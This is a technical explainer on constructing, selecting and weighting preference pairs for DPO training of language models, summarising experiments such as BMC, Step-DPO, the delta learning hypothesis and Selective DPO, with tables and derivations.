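A developer can create two responses that differ in the right way instead of searching for them. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an ordinary pair and have GPT-4 improve the losing response. They give GPT-4 the winning response as a guide and tell it to change as little as possible. The edited text becomes the new chosen response, the unedited losing response remains the rejected one, and the original winner isn't used in training.

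If the losing answer to "Why is the sky blue?" is three paragraphs long and wrong only in its claim about the sea, the new pair differs mainly in that claim. Tokens before the first edit are the same in both responses and have the same context, so their log-ratios cancel in the DPO margin. Any matching tokens after it follow different text, so their log-ratios cancel only partly.

The method, called BMC, also gives the changed tokens more weight. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response equally. BMC multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight λ:

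$$\lambda_t = \begin{cases} 1 + \min\!\left(\dfrac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; \delta\right) & \text{if token } t \text{ differs between the two responses}\\[2ex] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here y_{<t} stands for the tokens before token t, and δ is a cap. With δ = 3, a changed token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 3, and one with a probability of 0.1 has the maximum weight of 4. Giving less expected tokens more weight directs training on the chosen response to what the policy has yet to learn. In the rejected response, it puts most of the penalty where the mistake begins. Jiang and colleagues observed that the first token of a wrong passage tends to have a low probability, while the tokens after it have high ones because they follow naturally from the first.

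They tested the two parts of the method separately. For question answering and mathematics, the original pairs set a reference answer against the model's own attempt, and the trained model was Llama-2-7B. For chat, the pairs came from UltraFeedback:

| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
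| DPO on the original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Token weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Edited pairs only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| Both | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 20.8 |

Edited pairs helped more than token weights, and using both gave the best result in every column. The chat figures are length-controlled win rates, and part of the gain comes from shorter answers. For Llama-3-8B, edited pairs alone lowered the raw win rate from 14.8% to 14.4% and the Arena-Hard score from 17.6% to 16.8%. Adding token weights raised both measures above their levels with ordinary DPO.

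GPT-4 is much stronger than the models in these experiments, so its edits might help just by adding better text. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 edit the losing response without seeing the winning one. With token weights, this scored 64.3 on question answering and 19.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 65.1 and 22.4 when GPT-4 saw the winning response. GPT-4's own knowledge could therefore account for much of the gain on question answering, while seeing the winning response made more difference in chat. Llama-3-70B-Instruct did almost as well as GPT-4 as the editor.

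The opposite approach, damaging the winning response to make a new rejected one, scored 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating the subtle errors of a real losing response because they are trained to write good text.

Similarity alone does not make a pair useful. The researchers sorted the original UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance and trained Llama-3-8B on each. The most similar group gave a win rate of 7.7%, the third group 10.5% and the least similar 7.9%. Edited pairs from the third group differed about as much as the original pairs in the most similar group but gave 12.5%. The comparison is loose because the groups contain different prompts, but it suggests that the kind of difference between two responses matters more than the amount.

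The editing cost $44 for 15,732 question-answering examples, $228 for 40,000 mathematics problems and $876 for the 61,135 chat pairs (about 1.4 cents each). The token weights added less than 1% to training time.

### Pairs that split at one reasoning step

In a long mathematical solution, the first mistake often comes halfway through. DPO on whole solutions lowers the probability of the correct steps before the mistake as well as the mistake. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Step-DPO* that this is why DPO had improved mathematical reasoning so little, and they compare single steps instead.

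Consider a problem about 17 boxes of 6 pens and 9 loose pens. Both sides of the pair begin with the correct step 17 × 6 = 102. The chosen next step is 102 + 9 = 111 and the rejected one is 102 + 9 = 112. If s_{<k} denotes the shared correct steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

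This is the ordinary DPO loss with the shared steps added to the prompt, so only the data changes. Including the shared steps in both responses instead would give exactly the same loss, because their log-ratios would cancel. Separately sampled solutions seldom share their opening steps word for word, so the log-ratios of those steps don't cancel, and the later steps enter the loss as well.

Lai and colleagues make the pairs in three stages:

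1. They have the model solve problems with known answers, in numbered steps, and keep the solutions whose final answer is wrong.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each solution step by step until the first error, which becomes the rejected step.
3. The model starts again from the correct steps before the error and writes several continuations, which supply a correct next step.

Training on about 10,000 such pairs for fewer than 500 steps raised accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by nearly 3% for models with more than 70 billion parameters. Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K. These results date from 2024, before reinforcement learning with checkable answers became the standard way to train reasoning models. Lai and colleagues also found that correct steps written by the model itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4, in line with the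 case for on-policy data.

*GPO* (2025) connects this kind of pair to reinforcement learning. It assumes that the reference model generates both the shared steps and the two alternatives, and that the preferred alternative has the higher *advantage*, which measures how much better a step is than the average continuation from the same point. According to its theorem, the best policy under the step-level loss then imitates the reference model's steps, weighting each by exp(A/β), where A is the advantage. With β = 0.1, a step whose advantage is 0.1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average step. In the paper's experiments, combining DPO with a focus on critical steps raised all seven reported scores by 1 to 7 points over plain DPO.

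*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) points out that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one and relies heavily on people or GPT-4 to find it. *Full-Step-DPO* instead trains a process reward model to score individual steps and uses the scores for the whole chain of reasoning. *CPL* (2024) accepts that pairing at the first error may give more accurate preferences, but objects that this explores too few possible solutions. It adds advantage estimates to the DPO loss so that decisive steps count more than trivial ones.

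Finding the error takes the most work. One alternative to GPT-4 is to test a step by completing the solution from that point many times and checking the final answers. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes step labels based on at least eight completions per step. Labelling a ten-step solution this way takes at least 80 completions, whereas four or five whole responses are often enough for an ordinary pair. The paper's process reward model was trained on 3,600 chains of reasoning, and such a model can label further steps without new completions.

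Other methods obtain step-level pairs from search or from deliberate errors. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes tree search as a common approach. Tree search explores many continuations, estimates the value of each step and pairs high-value steps with low-value ones. For tasks that require a long series of actions, the survey describes a method that changes individual steps to find out which one caused a failure, then pairs that step with a corrected version. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Step-Controlled DPO, which generates errors at chosen steps, so the developer already knows where each mistake is. These artificial errors may differ from the ones the model makes itself, as apparently happened when Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 damage good responses.

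## Deciding which pairs to keep

Training on all the pairs may not give the best model, regardless of how a developer forms them. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that all four models they trained did better without the hardest half of UltraFeedback. Researchers have argued for three criteria for keeping a pair: the chosen response should be good, it should be clearly better than the rejected one, and the pair should suit the model being trained.

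Selecting pairs for a good chosen response can conflict with selecting them for a wide gap in quality. Two excellent answers to "Why is the sky blue?" give a good chosen response but almost no gap. A mediocre answer paired with nonsense has a wide gap, but the chosen response may be worse than what the model already writes.

### A good chosen response

The best evidence for the importance of the chosen response comes from Pan and colleagues. They collected responses to each prompt from several models, scored them with a reward model and kept five, ranging from best to worst. In one set of runs, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In the other, they always rejected the worst response and varied the chosen one. Every run started from the 8B Tülu 3 model after SFT and used β = 0.1. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and each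 score averages three runs:

| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, Open Assistant 2 | GSM8K, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 19.6 | 79.0 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 19.3 | 80.2 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 19.2 | 80.8 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 20.9 | 80.4 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 17.4 | 79.5 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 17.0 | 78.6 |
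| Low over worst | 25.8 | 15.2 | 79.3 |

Replacing a low-scoring chosen response with the best one, while keeping the worst response as the rejected one, added 10.7 points on UltraFeedback and 5.7 on Open Assistant 2. Replacing a high-scoring rejected response with the worst one, while keeping the best response as the chosen one, added only 2.9 and 1.3 points, respectively.

Both changes also widen the gap between the two responses, but the size of that gap doesn't seem to explain both gains. On UltraFeedback, worsening the rejected response widened the average gap in reward score by 5.3 points, compared with 4.0 points for improving the chosen response, yet it helped much less.

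The effect is mostly on chat. GSM8K scores on UltraFeedback varied by only about 2 points across pairings. They didn't rise steadily with the quality of the chosen response, although Pan and colleagues describe scores as rising on every benchmark. Poor chosen responses can also make the model worse. Training on any of the Open Assistant 2 datasets lowered its IFEval score from 74.3, but the score fell to about 72 with the best chosen responses and to 66.5 with the low-scoring ones.

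A second experiment separates quality from the gap more cleanly. Pan and colleagues built six datasets from UltraFeedback, including two in which they kept the chosen responses of another dataset and swapped in different rejected ones:

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
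| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the chosen responses were identical, the wider gap added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. With the gap held at about 3.5, chosen responses that scored 2.2 points higher added 8.7 points. The rejected responses in that comparison also had to score higher to keep the gap constant, but the swaps suggest that their quality mattered little.

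All of this relies on a reward model to measure quality, and Pan and colleagues provide some support for doing so. On 10,000 prompts where the reward model and a language-model judge ranked the responses differently, training on the reward model's labels produced a better policy than training on the judge's.

### Whether chosen quality is a ceiling

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses sets a ceiling on what DPO can achieve. Their own Theorem 4.3 shows that this is only partly right. It is the formula behind the earlier example of bulleted lists, in which the optimal policy is proportional to the reference model times π_w/π_l (the ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution) to the power 1/β. They prove this by setting a derivative of the loss to zero, but the earlier result on repeated labels gives a shorter route. Take any two responses a and b. When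 they meet in a pair, the odds that a is the chosen one are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

The loss on that pair is lowest when the margin equals the log of these odds, which is log(π_w(a)/π_l(a)) − log(π_w(b)/π_l(b)). If the implicit reward of every response is log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant, all pairs have their best margins simultaneously. Setting β log(π/π_ref) equal to that reward and solving for π gives the theorem. The argument holds even if the raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

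Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, worth 0, 1 and 2 points. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rejected responses come from the same distribution. The chosen responses come from a better one, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios π_w/π_l are then 0.4, 1 and 2.5. With β = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the ratios become 0.16, 1 and 6.25. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.08, 0.3 and 1.25, and dividing by their sum, 1.63, gives the policy:

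| Distribution | A | B | C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and rejected | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Chosen | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Optimal policy, β = 2 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 1.72 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The average quality of the chosen responses does not, in general, limit how good a DPO policy can be. Pan and colleagues support the idea of such a limit with the case β = 1, where the policy exactly copies the distribution of chosen responses. But at β = 0.5 the policy is already better than the data it learned from, and their experiments used β = 0.1.

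The theorem still implies a weaker limit, because a response that appears only on the rejected side ends up with probability zero. The policy therefore can't do better than the best chosen response. It also improves only if good responses are more common on the chosen side than on the rejected side. If C were equally common on both sides, nothing in the data would favor it, however good it was.

The ceiling does apply when the developer keeps the chosen responses fixed and continually replaces the rejected ones with fresh samples from the policy. Once the policy matches the chosen distribution, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same distribution, and the policy has nothing left to learn from the pairs. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' result that DPO in this setting approximately reduces to SFT. If the rejected responses are also fixed, the policy can keep moving away from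 them after it has matched the chosen ones.

### A clear gap

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can learn from two responses that are both worse than its own if one is better than the other. Under this hypothesis, SFT on the chosen responses should hurt the model, or at best not help, but preference tuning on the pairs should improve it beyond the quality of those responses.

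Their simplest test defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average, and the researchers trained it on responses with only two or three:

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 over 3 | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model toward three headings, while DPO pushed it far past anything in the data, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows the danger of training on a label that indicates a direction but no stopping point. If headings had been a spurious feature, DPO would have badly damaged the model.

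In a second test, the pairs differed in ordinary quality. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The gain is small, but both controls lowered the average. SFT on the model's own answers brought it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed brought it to 63.2.

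The larger test started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model that Pan and colleagues used. Tülu 3's own preference data contain responses from models as large as 72B, and labelling them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced all the responses with those of two small models, always choosing the larger model's response. Averages in the table cover 11 benchmarks:

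| DPO data | Chosen generator, average | Trained model, average | Chosen generator, GSM8K | Trained model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 | | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 | | 84.2 |

The best small-model dataset matched the original while using about 6% of the computation to generate responses. The GSM8K results for the Qwen 1.5B data are especially good evidence, because the trained model improved by almost 4 points on data from a generator 10 points worse than itself.

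However, models with similar averages can differ widely on individual tasks. On MATH, the Tülu SFT model scored 31.2 and Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1, so the trained model's rise to 42.6 could come from learning from a model that is better at math. The hypothesis requires the chosen response to be no better than the model's own, and that condition fails on MATH.

The same recipe raised OLMo-2-7B from 50.0 to 55.0, against 54.8 for OLMo 2's own preference data. Replacing the size rule with GPT-4o's labels made little difference to the Tülu model, which scored 62.9 instead of 63.4. The two methods gave the same label for 80.5% of pairs. Olmo 3's pairs use the same idea, and they also improved a model that got worse with further SFT on the chosen responses. The recipe doesn't work everywhere, since Curci and colleagues got much poorer results from single pairs of generators.

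To find out how wide the gap should be, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap up to a gap of about 0.55, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until they roughly matched the level of the model being trained, but brought little further gain after that. This second comparison used only the best dataset for each model that generated chosen responses, so it shows what each can achieve when the rejected responses come from a well-matched model.

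Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model. Training lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to avoid good answers, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

### Why two weak teachers can help

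Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a classifier that labels a point by the sign of a weighted sum of its coordinates. The weights form a vector θ, and an unknown vector θ\* determines the true labels. If the points are normally distributed, a classifier's accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between its vector and θ\*.

Suppose a student has α₀ = 0.9, which makes it 86% accurate. Two teachers have α_c = 0.5 and α_r = 0.3, so they are only 67% and 60% accurate. For each point, training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. On average, each step moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, each scaled to length 1:

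$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The part of v that points along θ\* has length α_c − α_r = 0.2. It is positive because the first teacher is better than the second, even though both are worse than the student. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. The student improves at first if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_v\rangle > 0$$

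where u₀ and u_v are the parts of the student's vector (scaled to length 1) and of v that are perpendicular to θ\*. The useful term is 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038. The other term depends on whether the teachers' errors line up with the student's. If all three make unrelated errors, its typical size is about 0.5/√d in d dimensions, or 0.05 in 100 dimensions and 0.005 in 10,000. In high dimensions the useful term therefore nearly always wins.

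Training still has to stop before the student starts to learn the teachers' errors. The student improves at first, but the loss in the proof keeps pushing it along v, which would be only about 55% accurate as a classifier in this example.

The proof's main weakness as an account of language models is that it treats errors as random vectors. Language models train on much the same text, so their errors may line up more often than random vectors do. Mistakes common to both teachers cancel in v, but training reinforces mistakes that the student shares with only the better teacher. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model.

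### Gaps between reasoning traces

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the hypothesis on reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on solutions to mathematics problems and also evaluated it on other sciences and code. Preferring s1-7B's solutions to s1-3B's, without checking any answers, worked about as well as preferring DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to its incorrect ones. SFT on the s1-7B solutions made the model worse, as the hypothesis predicts.

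They then kept s1-3B as the rejected generator and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen responses. Performance hardly changed on mathematics but rose on science and code. A judge also graded each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence (how well each step follows from the one before). The average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

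Lee and colleagues attribute the gains outside mathematics to the wider gap. But with the rejected generator fixed, a stronger chosen generator both widens the gap and improves the chosen responses, so the results fit Pan and colleagues' explanation equally well. To distinguish the two explanations, Lee and colleagues would have to hold the chosen responses fixed and vary the rejected ones.

Whether the answers were correct mattered surprisingly little. The researchers took Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 problems and built pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. The base model scored about 71.1 on mathematics. Choosing correct solutions over incorrect ones raised this to 73.0, and choosing one incorrect solution over another raised it to 71.9. Choosing one correct solution over another, or even an incorrect solution over a correct one, gave scores between those two.

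Lee and colleagues infer from this that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. The reversed pairs make that hard to accept without further evidence. Incorrect solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so training the model to prefer them should have made it worse, as reversed labels did in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Some of the gain may come from an effect of DPO on these solutions that depends little on which one is labeled as preferred.

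They also tried selecting individual pairs. From 16,500 pairs that preferred s1-32B's response to s1-3B's, they took the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the largest gap on one of the five qualities. Training on the full set gave 60% accuracy on hard mathematics, and training on the sets of 5,000 came within 0.65 points of that. Step coherence was the most reliable of the five qualities for selecting pairs. They compared the selected sets with the full set, so the results don't show how much better the selected pairs were than a random 5,000.

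### Pairs within the model's reach

A pair can have a good chosen response and a clear gap, yet be too subtle for the model to learn from. Gao and colleagues held pairs out of training and measured each one's difficulty by when the model learned it, meaning the first step after which its margin stayed above 0.4. The order in which pairs were learned was very stable across runs with different random seeds and training data, which suggests that some pairs really are harder than others.

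Computing this for a whole dataset would take too long, so they use validation loss, which is the DPO loss on a pair after training on other pairs. It ranks pairs almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.93. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the data into two random halves, and train one model on each with DPO.
2. Use each model to compute the loss on the half that it didn't train on.
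3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest loss, from easiest to hardest.

On UltraFeedback, they kept the easiest half. Shuffling those pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit comes mainly from leaving out the hard pairs. The table gives results for two models after SFT, with length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

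| Method | Mistral-7B, controlled | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| DPO with suspect labels flipped | 15.4 | 13.1 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 15.2 | 12.7 | 17.7 | 14.8 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

These gains are large, but their exact size is uncertain because the plain DPO scores come from an earlier paper. The researchers' own comparisons, with three seeds per setting, also favored the easier pairs on four models and two datasets. The raw win rate rose more than the controlled one because Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses, which could be a side effect of the filter. If the longer response usually wins in the data, a model trained on one half will predict that longer responses win in the other half. Pairs in which the shorter response won will then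 have a high loss, and the filter will remove them.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs are beyond the model's capacity, not simply mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, performance did not recover. This rules out most of those labels being wrong, but a smaller share could still be. If a third were wrong, reversing all of them would correct that third and make the other two-thirds wrong. Performance would also fail to recover if the pairs were near-ties, since neither label helps much.

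The better evidence for the capacity explanation is that larger models could use more of the data. In a test on a smaller dataset, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3B Qwen 2.5 model to 81% for the 14B version. These figures come from a curve fitted to ten runs for each model, and the test covers only one model family. A 7B model also benefited somewhat from a difficulty ranking by 3B models, but less than from its own, so difficulty is partly shared between models and partly specific to each.

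### Pairs that help one model and harm another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, a separate paper from the DOTA study, go further and argue that the value of a pair depends on the model. They estimate this value with an influence score:

$$\mathrm{IF}(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell(d)$$

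Here ℓ(d) is the loss on one training pair, and L_val is the average loss on a set of validation pairs. If the score is positive, a small training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss.

Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by score and continued training two small models on each third. Only the middle third steadily lowered the loss on separate test pairs and raised the average margin. The loss rose with the lowest third, and with the highest it fell at first and then rose. The average margin still grew with the highest third because the models were widening a few margins that were already large while others shrank. The researchers attribute the middle third's advantage to the validation set, which contains subjective labels and so is an imperfect guide to what people prefer.

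Influence scores are slow to compute because they need a gradient for every pair. Computing them for 5,000 pairs with a 1B model took about ten hours on one GPU. The LossDiff-IRM method instead uses two quantities that need no gradients and take about five minutes to compute. One is the difference between the current model's loss on the pair and the loss of a second model trained on the validation set. The other is the current model's margin on the pair. LossDiff-IRM keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both.

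They compared it with other ways of choosing 64% of the data. The table gives the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model on AlpacaEval:

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Best 64% by GPT-4 score | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| Best 64% by reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| 64% selected by LossDiff-IRM | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped | 61.2 | 58.3 |

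The comparison with a random 64% shows that using fewer pairs doesn't help by itself. The GPT-4 scores helped one model but not the other, which fits the claim that no fixed ranking suits every model. The selected sets also overlapped more between models from the same family than between models from different families. A more direct test of the claim would be to train each model on the pairs selected for the other.

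Forming new pairs sometimes suited the data to the model better than selecting existing ones. RS-DPO, which forms them from the SFT model's own responses, scored 74.1 on Qwen3-8B, ahead of LossDiff-IRM's 71.5. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 84.8, behind LossDiff-IRM but ahead of both outside scores.

### What data cleaning can establish

Filtering by difficulty or influence overlaps with data cleaning, the attempt to find and remove wrong labels. *Clean First, Align Later (2025)*, a benchmark of cleaning methods, notes that it is hard to know whether cleaning has succeeded because preference data have no ground truth to check the labels against. The benchmark therefore evaluates a cleaning method by how well a model trained on the cleaned data performs. As a remedy, it proposes a dataset in which people have verified some of the labels.

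Until such data exist, an improvement in a model after filtering doesn't prove that the deleted labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues' filter greatly improved their models, while reversing the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores barely improved them. The deleted pairs might also be useful for training a larger model. Permanently removing them from a shared dataset makes them unavailable to every model trained on it later, so it is safer to record each pair's scores and filter separately for each model.

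### Where the results conflict

Studies disagree most about how much the quality of the chosen response matters. Pan and colleagues found that improving it helped far more than widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, while Geng and colleagues found little benefit from improving it once it was as good as the model's own answers. Model strength can't explain the disagreement, since both teams started from the same 8B checkpoint.

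Part of the difference comes from what they measured. Pan and colleagues' large effects are on AlpacaEval 2, and their GSM8K scores barely moved. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, only one of which measures chat in this way. They also chose responses differently. For each prompt, Pan and colleagues took the response that a reward model scored highest among several, and a chat judge may score the same kinds of responses highly. Geng and colleagues used one generator's responses regardless of quality.

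The two teams largely agree about the gap itself. Both found that widening it stops helping much after a certain point, and so did Xiao and colleagues when they varied the rejected response. Lee and colleagues' continuing gains on science and code look like an exception, but higher-quality chosen responses could explain them.

The failure of Geng and colleagues' 72B-over-32B pairs counts against the view that chosen quality matters most, because those chosen responses were the best available. Theorem 4.3 suggests one reason they failed. If an 8B model often writes answers that neither large model would write, π_w and π_l are both close to zero for those answers, so their ratio provides almost no information about them. The data compare two kinds of excellent answer and reveal little about the 8B model's own mistakes. A weaker model generating the rejected responses is more likely to make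 similar mistakes.

Gao and colleagues keep the easiest pairs, while Zhang and colleagues discard pairs with the largest margins as well as the smallest. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams measure different things. Gao and colleagues compute the loss on pairs the model has never seen, so a low loss means that the pair fits a general pattern. Zhang and colleagues first train the model on the pairs they are scoring, so a large margin can also mean that the model has memorized the pair.

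β could change how much any such filter is worth. Consider an easy pair whose log-ratios differ by 40 in the right direction, and a hard pair whose log-ratios differ by 40 in the wrong one. At β = 0.01, the value Gao and colleagues used, the margins are 0.4 and −0.4, and the hard pair's weight in the gradient is 1.5 times that of the easy pair. At β = 0.1, the margins would be 4 and −4, and the hard pair would have 55 times the weight. Gaps this large are less likely to develop at the higher β, but hard pairs might still do more harm there than Gao and colleagues observed. They varied the learning rate and the share of data, but kept β the same.

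### An order for applying the criteria

A developer can combine the criteria by starting with the checks that rule out clearly unhelpful pairs and leaving the most expensive filter until last:

1. **Compare the chosen responses with the model's own.** Sample answers from the model, score them with the same reward model or judge, and drop pairs whose chosen response is clearly worse. Geng and colleagues' results show that weaker chosen responses can still help, but they help less, and Pan and colleagues' show that they can damage instruction following.
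2. **Require a dependable gap.** Remove near-ties and pairs on which the label and an independent score disagree. The gap needs to be wide enough to trust, and making it as wide as possible brings little more. If both generators are much stronger than the model, replace the rejected responses with weaker ones, or with the model's own.
3. **Spend what remains of the budget on better chosen responses.** This matters most for chat. For mathematics and other tasks with definite answers, the evidence that it helps is much weaker.
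4. **Filter for the particular model.** Selective DPO trains six models on half the data each and a final one on the selected half, which comes to about 3.5 times the training of a single ordinary run. It makes sense to try several cutoffs, because larger models can use more of the hard pairs, and to train on a random subset of the same size for comparison. Before deleting anything, the developer should also check whether the filter is removing mostly short chosen responses or one type of task.

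The first and last steps depend on the model, so the developer has to repeat them for each new model. The developer can store the scores for the chosen responses and for the gap between the two responses in each pair with the dataset, and reuse them.

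## Weighting pairs by preference level

Filtering gives a weight of 1 in the loss to the pairs it keeps and 0 to the pairs it drops. A developer who knows how strong each preference is can weight the pairs by strength instead. In the blue sky example, both pairs can stay in the data, with A over C (a good answer against a wrong one) counting for more than A over B (a good answer against a slightly clumsier one).

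### Weights, offsets and soft labels

Strength can enter a pairwise loss in three ways. The developer can multiply the loss by a weight w, require a larger margin by subtracting an offset Δ, or replace the label with a probability p that the chosen response really is better. Writing m for the margin, the losses on one pair are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{weight}} = -\,w\log\sigma(m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{offset}} = -\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$$

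$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}} = -\,p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The soft-label loss is the formula for repeated labels, and label smoothing is the special case in which every pair has the same p. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−m). The three changes turn it into w·σ(−m), σ(Δ − m) and p − σ(m). The table gives the results at three margins:

| Loss | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 3 | Best margin |
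|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0.047 | no finite value |
| Weight of 2 | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.095 | no finite value |
| Offset of 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.119 | no finite value |
| Soft label, p = 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.178 | −0.153 | 1.39 |

Multiplying a pair's loss by a weight scales its gradient without changing the margin that minimizes the loss. An offset is subtracted from the margin, which shifts the whole loss curve. At a margin of 0.5, a pair with an offset of 1 is treated like an ordinary pair at −0.5, so the factor that scales its gradient rises from 0.378 to 0.622. A soft label sets a finite target for the margin, and if the margin exceeds that target, the gradient pushes it back down.

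*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the offset a target margin. The term is a little misleading because the pull continues past the offset, though the paper adds that the loss gets close to its minimum only when the margin is far above the offset. For pairs that the policy already separates well, an offset of 1 multiplies the pull by almost e (about 2.7), much as a weight would. It hardly changes the pull on pairs that the policy ranks strongly in the wrong order, because that pull is already close to 1.

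The effect of an offset also depends on β. An offset of 1 corresponds to a gap of 10 between the log-ratios when β = 0.1 and a gap of 2 when β = 0.5. A developer who changes β without changing the offsets therefore changes the gaps they correspond to.

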